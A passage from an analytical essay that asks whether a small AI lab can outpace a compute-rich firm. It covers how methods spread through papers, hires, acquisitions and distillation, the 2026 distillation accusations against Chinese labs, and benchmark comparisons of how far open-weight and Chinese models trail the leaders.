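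The meek models argument mainly supports the claim that the lab can improve faster than the firm, and only on measures with an upper limit. If the lab scores 80% and the firm 90%, shared progress might take them to 95% and 98%. The lab would gain 15 points and the firm 8, even though the lab hadn't closed the gap in compute or invented anything. On task length, the same progress would leave the firm just as far ahead in relative terms and further ahead in hours, so whether the lab is catching up depends on the measure.

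Neither argument shows who will make the next discovery. The secret sauce study comes closest, since it finds lasting differences between developers, but a company can have efficient models because it invented a method, copied one or bought better data.

The lab's chances on any of these measures also depend on how many of the firm's methods it learns. The fixed-gap calculation assumes that both sides get the full 2.8-fold improvement each year. If the firm made all of that progress and kept it secret, and the lab found nothing of its own, a tenfold gap in effective compute would grow to almost eightyfold in two years.

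## Whether a discovery stays with the lab that makes it

The eightyfold gap would open only if the firm kept every new method to itself, but in practice methods spread in both directions. If a small lab finds a great idea, it can outpace the firm only until the firm copies the idea. Without a discovery of its own, the lab can keep up only by copying, because merely improving as fast as the firm would never close the gap.

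Economists think spillovers matter a great deal, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Even if that relationship held over a tenfold increase in spending, which is doubtful, the company's value would rise by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. This is only a rough guide, because market value is a poor stand-in for effective compute.

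### Papers, people and purchases

Anyone can read a published paper, but a lab with few chips may save more by reading it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model and lists what failed. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gains on the AIME contest when DeepSeek started from models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. A second model that graded each step of the reasoning wasn't worth the compute it took, and the kind of tree search that had worked for AlphaGo was hard to apply to text. A small lab that reads this can skip several expensive experiments.

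The firm can also read published methods, since large labs still follow the academic literature, and it gains more than the small lab from those that are scale-dependent. The small lab therefore benefits when the firm publishes, but usually hurts itself by publishing its own best method.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them that isn't in any paper. Epoch AI gives the example of people who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French developer. But others move from small labs to large ones, and many leave universities for industry. Large labs pay more, so these moves probably favour the large firm on balance. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

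The firm can also buy the lab. Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to acquire Safe Superintelligence while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever refused, but a co-founder left for Meta. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone exceeds that valuation, so a firm of this size can afford to buy a promising competitor. The lab stays independent only if its founders and investors refuse to sell. Acquisitions also make it harder to credit past discoveries to either small labs or large firms. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so AlphaGo and AlphaFold count as discoveries of a compute-rich company, although the team that made them began as a small lab.

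### Rebuilding a method from hints

A competitor may need very little information to rebuild a method. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In late 2020 it easily won CASP14, a contest to predict protein shapes that the organizers keep secret. DeepMind outlined the system at the contest's conference but did not publish the full method until July 15, 2021. On the same day, a mostly academic team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to matching AlphaFold 2.

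In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five things they had learned about AlphaFold 2 from the conference. It started from raw alignments of related proteins instead of statistics derived from them. It used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to connect distant parts of the protein. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances, then refined the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind had trained all the parts together, from the sequence to the final shape.

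The team tried many ways of combining these features. Their first network with two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances, did considerably better than their earlier method, which had come second to AlphaFold 2 in the contest. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates, which was their own idea, and the results improved again.

On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80.3, where 100 is a perfect match, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read both scores off a chart. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining difference arose because their GPUs lacked the memory for larger models. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU once it had searched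 for related proteins.

About seven months after the contest, a much poorer group had achieved most of DeepMind's performance. A large firm copying a small lab would have an easier time, since it could do the trial and error in parallel and wouldn't run short of memory. But DeepMind had described five of its method's main features at a conference, which a lab that wanted to protect its method would not do.

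OpenAI revealed less about o1 in September 2024, yet competitors followed it even faster. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the method within two weeks of the announcement. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after one showed it was possible. Both delays are counted from the announcement, though, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before that.

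### How distillation works

Distillation lets a lab copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. The term originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. If the larger model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 4%, the small one learns both numbers. Companies usually hide these probabilities, so a competitor sees only the word "Paris". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the term for training on text that a stronger model writes, which is a kind of synthetic data.

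DeepSeek used the simpler method on its own R1. It collected 800,000 samples (about 4 billion tokens), most of them written by R1, and trained several smaller open models to reproduce them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, that is roughly 850 hours on one H100, or $1,700. By Epoch AI's estimate, training R1 itself took about 5,000 times as much compute. This comparison leaves out the compute Alibaba used to pretrain the smaller model.

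| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

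The smallest model scores three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME contest, but does only somewhat better than guessing on GPQA's four-choice science questions. MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro show the same contrast between mathematics and knowledge. The choice of starting model matters as well as its size. A distilled version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama does slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version.

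A lab can also use a stronger model without imitating its answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes developers using such models to remove bad examples from training data and to grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In all these uses, the stronger model runs on its owner's chips, so the lab benefits from some of the firm's inference compute and keeps its own for other work.

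### How much of the gap it closes

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but doesn't close a tenfold one. Its estimates depend heavily on the test used. Judging by R1's distilled versions, distillation cuts the pretraining compute needed several-fold for GPQA and by several orders of magnitude for MATH.

The gains in broader ability seem smaller. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method, so distillation reduced the tokens needed at most sixfold. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are often noticeably worse at recalling facts.

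If "several times" means three to five, distillation would reduce the tenfold gap in the level reading to a factor of two or three. The hundredfold gap in the growth reading would still be twentyfold or more. The lab would also be catching up to a model the firm has already released, while the firm trains the next one.

A lab can surpass its teacher model if it continues with its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected this step to improve its distilled models substantially but left it to others. It also concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore save a small lab much of the cost of getting near the frontier, and the lab can then use its own compute to pursue an original idea, which may be more useful to it than the imitation.

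### Open models as teachers

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the values of its parameters), others can study its design and see the probabilities that companies normally hide. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a lab may not need access to Claude or GPT. One lab's gains can then spread to many others. CNAS worries that a Chinese developer that has learned from an American model may publish weights that its competitors can also learn from.

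American labs benefit from open models too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself but used data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow competitors to use their models this way. Open weights mostly help whoever is behind, including a large firm that has missed a discovery. For a small lab that has made one, publishing the weights would be one of the quickest ways to lose its advantage.

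### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column of the table uses Nathan Lambert's estimate, quoted by CNAS, that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total.

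| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | 120–325 billion |

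A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as much as R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS overstates the difference when it argues that even a third would be orders of magnitude more. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, but its share may have contained nearly as much text as the samples it used to distil R1.

When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a new model's outputs can reach a competitor almost as soon as the model goes on sale.

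Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, infrastructure details and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also has an interest here, since it supports export controls and uses the accusations to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed.

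The US government later made broader claims. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard for the investigation. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot at the end of September.

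The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies valued the data, but not how much it improved their models. Some details are also hard to make sense of. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so they could have influenced only later versions.

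Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had given a more specific reply in July, when a White House adviser accused the company of copying Claude Fable 5. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes Xian's sarcastic remark that Moonshot must have trained a whole frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's release on July 1 and Kimi K3's on July 15.

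The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable's outputs influenced much of K3's pretraining. But fine-tuning comes last and takes far less compute, so 15 days could be enough for it. Anthropic had also offered Fable 5 for a few days in June, before a US export-control order forced it to withdraw the model, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from frontier models gives a lab a very good start on reasoning but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. DeepSeek has published one experiment that supports this. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning because it was released before o1. The model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's conventionally tuned version. This shows that the method works without a teacher model,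 but not that R1 was trained without one.

Measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the data. The best indirect evidence is probably that MiniMax and Zhipu still used most of their development compute for research, so copying hadn't removed their need to explore.

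### Models that a firm keeps to itself

A firm can prevent distillation by not releasing its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. It launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9. Although the delay was for security, it made competitors wait about two months for access to a comparable model. A longer delay would protect a firm's lead better, but the firm would lose revenue it needs to buy its next chips.

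Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing access to the best American models would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. Independent labs that depend on distillation would suffer most, because they lack the data that large technology companies get from their own products.

Blocking access to a model that a firm sells is harder. Anthropic describes resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts, including one reseller that managed more than 20,000 at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. In that case, the firm may never see a suspicious request.

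### How long the secret has to last

Suppose, on the level reading, that the lab finds a method with an efficiency multiplier of 10. It spends three months confirming that the method works in larger models, three on the final training run, and one on fine-tuning and release, so its model comes out seven months after the discovery. The length of the training run is Epoch AI's rough figure, and the other two durations are assumptions.

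Once the firm learns of the method, rebuilding it could take two weeks, as Anthropic reportedly needed for o1, or about six months, as with RoseTTAFold if its four weeks of training are left out. To match the lab's model, the firm then needs only a training run of the same size. With ten times the chips, it could finish that run in about nine days, if the work divides perfectly among them. Another month for fine-tuning and release brings the total to 1.8 or 7.3 months.

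If the lab wants to stay ahead for some time after its release, it has to keep the secret for

secrecy needed = lab's time to release + length of lead − firm's time to match.

| | Firm rebuilds in 2 weeks | Firm rebuilds in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy needed to release first | 5.2 months | none |
| Secrecy needed to lead for six months | 11.2 months | 5.7 months |
| Time from leak to a full-sized model with the method | 4.5 months | 10 months |

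With its full-sized model, the firm is at least ten times ahead in effective compute again. The 11.2 months would be especially hard to achieve, because the lab would have to keep the secret for four months after the model's release. By then competitors would know that something had worked, and they could also distil the model.

A small lab may be better than a large one at keeping a secret before release, since fewer people need to know it. If 20 people understand the method and each has a 10% chance per year of leaving for a competitor, there is only a 29% chance that all of them stay for seven months. With five people, the chance is 74%. But the lab can't prevent the large firm from finding the method independently.

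The calculation also favors the lab by assuming that both improve equally in everything else, and even then a multiplier of 10 only makes the lab equal to the firm. If the firm also made its methods 3 times as efficient per year in secret, it would gain a factor of 1.9 over the seven months, and the lab would need a multiplier of about 19 to match it. In the growth reading, a tenfold improvement still leaves the lab behind by a factor of ten, so it would not have the leading model however long it kept the discovery secret. It would need a second discovery as large as the first before the firm had copied either.

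## What happened when small labs competed with large ones

Some labs have closed large compute gaps without a discovery equivalent to ten times more compute, often because a competitor with more compute was using it for something else. Company histories are weak evidence about the effect of compute because the labs also differed in staff, data and timing. But they show factors that a formula for research leaves out, such as a firm neglecting a method it invented.

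Several cases below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little less than a month of progress.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as the poorer lab

In 2017, by Sutskever's estimate, Google Brain had more than 160 times as many GPUs as OpenAI. OpenAI also once had a hard limit of 150 employees and let people go to stay under it, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. Google had invented the transformer, but OpenAI scaled it up to GPT-3 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had no comparable public chatbot until the following year.

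OpenAI overtaking Google is the best example of a small lab passing a large firm, but OpenAI was no longer small when it happened. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and later supplied the chips for GPT-4. Google also divided its chips among many projects, so each company's total compute is a poor guide to how much it used for each language model. OpenAI may have used as much compute for its largest model as Google was willing to use for any of its own.

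Both sides of the dispute can cite this case as evidence. OpenAI won by betting on scale, but it made that bet because of a belief about scale that Google was slower to act on. OpenAI's lead shrank once Google concentrated on the same problem. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 on the ECI, while GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, scored 150.

Anthropic later overcame a smaller gap. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put its cloud bill at just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the ECI, two points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but led by three points on Epoch AI's index for software engineering. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

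So a lab can match a rival with about 2.5 times as much compute, at least when both have excellent researchers and more than a thousand employees. Anthropic's 2026 models are weaker evidence for this, because the compute gap was narrowing while the company built them. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and it spent much of the money on chips. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute, while OpenAI averaged $12.5 billion a quarter.

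### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek's R1 comes closer to the question's tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists roughly 200 contributors, while OpenAI had more than 1,000 employees, according to JNS.

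When R1 came out, it did not match OpenAI's best model. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first proprietary model with the same score on the Progress Index and the public release of the open model's weights. R1's lag was 130 days, counted from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The full version of o1 followed in December. On the ECI, DeepSeek matched the full o1 only with an updated R1 in May 2025. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scores about five points higher. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before the original R1 came out.

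| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 (a guess) | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
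| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | – | 155.1 |

General progress accounts for part of DeepSeek's tenfold saving. If methods improve between 3- and 10-fold a year, 130 days of progress would account for a factor of about 1.5 to 2.3. The remaining factor of four to seven could come from DeepSeek's own methods, from what it learned by following OpenAI, or from an error in the guess about o1. The comparison covers only the training of the finished models, not the exploration that DeepSeek could skip as a follower.

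The timing helped too. Reasoning gave a much larger boost than most innovations, and in early 2025 every lab was still working out how to do it. A follower has less to catch up on just after the method changes, because the leader has had little time to refine the new one.

Moonshot has stayed close for longer. Its Kimi K2.5, released almost six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it on the ECI with less than a tenth of its estimated compute. K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about an 86th of the compute, although the uncertainty ranges of all three models overlap. But K2.5 never led, because OpenAI's best model at the time scored 154.

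Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 and was 95 days behind when its weights came out. To make K3.1 Pro, Moonshot trained K3 further with large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and replaced some of its attention layers with a more efficient kind, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

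K3.1 Pro's results are uneven. It scores 51.7 on SWE Marathon, a software engineering test, compared with 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 45.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions, it scores 39.4, compared with 65.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 55.1 for Claude Fable 5.1. IT之家 also reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in users' real sessions.

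Moonshot also grew rather than staying small and relying on better ideas. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. If we assume it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as K2.5's whole training. American accusations that Moonshot distilled Claude make it even harder to tell how much of its progress came from its own research.

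### Meta and xAI

Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. In the middle of that year, though, Meta was using roughly half of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best proprietary models when it came out in July 2024. The next generation, Llama 4, did so much worse that Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, for a closed model.

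Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then offered top researchers enormous pay packages, hand-delivered soup to some of them and promised the new group "industry-leading levels of compute". In April 2026 the group released Muse Spark, which scored less than three points below the best available model on the ECI, a gap of about two months at the recent pace of progress.

After Llama 4, Meta changed its researchers and gave frontier AI a larger share of its chips, and its results improved. Meta had plenty of chips both before and after, which suggests that people and ideas mattered more than compute, but outsiders can't separate the effects of the two changes. A small lab could not easily copy the recovery, since Meta paid for it with the profits of a very large company.

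xAI's problem seems to have been efficiency. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, by Epoch AI's latest estimates, and scored almost three points lower. An earlier study put the compute ratio at about five. xAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so it may have used an unusually large share for training runs and had less left for research.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since rented much of its computing capacity to competitors. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, and Epoch AI lists Google as another customer. This suggests that xAI needed more than extra compute to take the lead. But SpaceX also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so xAI would not necessarily have less compute than before, and the rent could pay for newer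 chips.

xAI's history offers some support for the scale view as well. The company started in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 roughly matched o3 on the ECI. Building very large data centers quickly may be enough to join the leading group, even if it isn't enough to stay there. In any case, only one model can be the best at a given moment. Among five labs with enormous amounts of compute, at least four will always have compute without the lead, so these two cases refute only the claim that compute guarantees first place.

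### Start-ups that put research first

The new research labs should be the most direct test of whether ideas can beat scale, but most have little to show so far. The table uses FutureSearch's figures unless the text below gives another source. The scores are from Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index. The best models score about 62 on it, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

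| Lab and founder | Raised | Staff | Compute | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | about $8 billion | about 50 | priority access to Nvidia's next systems | nothing |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | over $2 billion | – | at least 1 gigawatt from Nvidia, starting in 2027 | Tinker; Inkling (about 25); Inkling 2 Small (31) |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | about $4.6 billion | about 230 | rents part of Colossus 2 for $150 million a month | Beam 1.0 (30) |
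| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | $1.1 billion | – | a large Nvidia cluster on Google Cloud | no product |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | $1.03 billion | – | – | nothing that text rankings cover |

Safe Superintelligence is the closest real-world match for the small lab. The Decoder reported that it once relied mainly on Google's chips. Its deal with Nvidia should increase its compute tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in that time, the gap between them will shrink 2.5-fold, whereas in the growth reading it would widen tenfold.

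The gap would still be very large. FutureSearch's central forecast is that Safe Superintelligence will have 0.29 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2028, with a range from 0.06 to 1.09. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects more than ten in 2027. If OpenAI reached ten and then stopped growing, it would still have over thirty times the capacity in Safe Superintelligence's central forecast.

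The lab's results are still known only through rumor. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* quoted an investor who expected a first model within days. The article also repeated speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document, which would be a departure from current methods. A FutureSearch comparison updated after mid-October still describes the lab as deliberately releasing nothing. Sutskever has said only that the research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works.

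Thinking Machines, which Murati founded after leaving her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer, took a more commercial route. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models. In July 2026 it released an open-weight model, Inkling (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Inkling 2 Small followed in November. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* attributes the model's gains to more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run.

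Thinking Machines Lab had lost a third of its team by November, some of them to Meta, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. This does not seem to have discouraged investors. The company was preparing to raise about $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reports that Nvidia would supply about half the money.

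Reflection AI has hired faster than the others, growing from about 60 people to 230 in a year. It depends on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Its Beam 1.0 scored 30 in October, when the fifth-best model scored 54.

Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has concentrated on hiring and raising money. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the company added six "cofounders" in September, four of them Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind. One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. LeCun's AMI Labs has completed one funding round, which valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to FutureSearch. Its world models could succeed for years without appearing on a ranking of language models.

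Thinking Machines and Reflection have reached about half the leaders' score with billions of dollars. But they used fairly conventional methods, and Inkling 2 Small uses only 17 billion parameters at a time, so their scores are weak evidence about whether a new idea could beat scale. The labs with the most unusual ideas have published no comparable results, but they are also young. Ineffable and AMI Labs are about a year old, and OpenAI released ChatGPT almost seven years after it was founded.

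The slow start is typical of the group. Of the 29 new labs that The Economist counted, fewer than 35% had a commercial product and just over half had published any code, according to Singh. FutureSearch's central estimates for a first frontier model are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines, each with a range of ten years or more.

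### How far behind the followers are

Chinese labs and open-weight developers offer a larger sample, because most of them have much less compute than the American leaders. The two groups overlap heavily. Estimates of their lag vary with the models and tests that researchers choose:

| Who is behind | Measure | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average from January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (8 points) |
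| Chinese models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | Progress Index | 177 days |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

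The first row comes from Epoch AI and the second from its comparison of the two countries, which also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks. The difference between them is a reason for caution about the shorter estimates, since developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that labs can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. On that index, K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

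The estimated lag also depends on how it is counted. Labs release models in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a researcher can count from the leader's model just above, count from the one just below, or fit a smooth line. For example, Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models as four months, but dividing its eight-point gap by its rate of 14 points a year gives almost seven months.

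Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is much more optimistic. It concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by just 2.7% in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). But even a small percentage lead can represent months of progress. On the ECI, 2.7% of the best score at that time would be about four points, or three to four months.

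It is unclear whether open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones. Epoch AI previously estimated the lag at three months, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) describes the increase since October 2025 as slight. The release lags Raschka calculates for leading models show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

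The direction of a trend can depend on its starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, a month after V3. Extrapolation has not worked well either. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Dborin, predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on the same day that Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

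The compute gap is just as hard to follow. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that it had not changed much overall, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Company spending suggests that the gap has since widened for at least one lab, Zhipu. Even if Zhipu had spent its whole research and development budget for the first half of 2026 on compute, its research compute spending would have grown only 1.6-fold in a year. If Anthropic's research compute spending grew fourfold, as its total compute spending did, the gap between the two widened by a factor of at least 2.4.

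The research equation's assumptions give a rough estimate of how much a wider compute gap should delay a smaller lab. If training compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. A lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about ten months behind, and widening the gap 2.4-fold would add almost four months. No general measure shows the lag growing that much. But a model released in 2026 depends partly on compute its developer used earlier, so the effect may not have appeared yet.

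The same calculation suggests that the followers have done better than their compute would predict. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only 2.5- to 5-fold. Labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute would therefore have performed as if they had two to four times as much compute as they did, which is about the gain Epoch AI expects from distillation. If the large labs are holding back stronger models, the true lag is longer and the followers have gained less.

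### Which labs people remember

People remember the small labs that succeeded better than the ones that failed. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and less than a year later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. People discussing what small teams can do rarely mention Inflection, but they constantly bring up DeepSeek. Large companies' failures are much harder to forget, because companies like Meta are famous for other reasons.

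Looking only at successes can hide an advantage of size. Suppose 30 small labs each have a 3% chance of building the best model and five large labs each have a 15% chance. On average, the small labs will produce 0.9 successes and the large ones 0.75. Someone who knew only about the successes would conclude that size hardly matters, although each large lab is five times as likely to succeed as a small one.

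Judging labs by their present size can make large labs look more inventive than they were, because an inventive small lab may later become a large one. Epoch AI credits compute-rich labs, including OpenAI, with scaling laws and reasoning models. That is fair for the reasoning model o1, but OpenAI published its scaling laws in 2020, when it had far less compute than Google. It acquired most of its compute only after ChatGPT had brought it customers and investors.

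To avoid both mistakes, researchers would have to record each lab's compute and staff before anyone knows the outcome, then follow all the labs, including those that close or are sold. The Economist's 29 labs could serve as the sample. If one of them leads the field in 2031, researchers should count the compute it had when it made its discovery, not what it could buy afterwards.

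## What changes when compute can do the research

In the calculations so far, people came up with the ideas and used compute to run experiments. AI systems now do some of the research themselves, so a company can also use inference compute to run AI researchers. More chips might then relieve a shortage of ideas.

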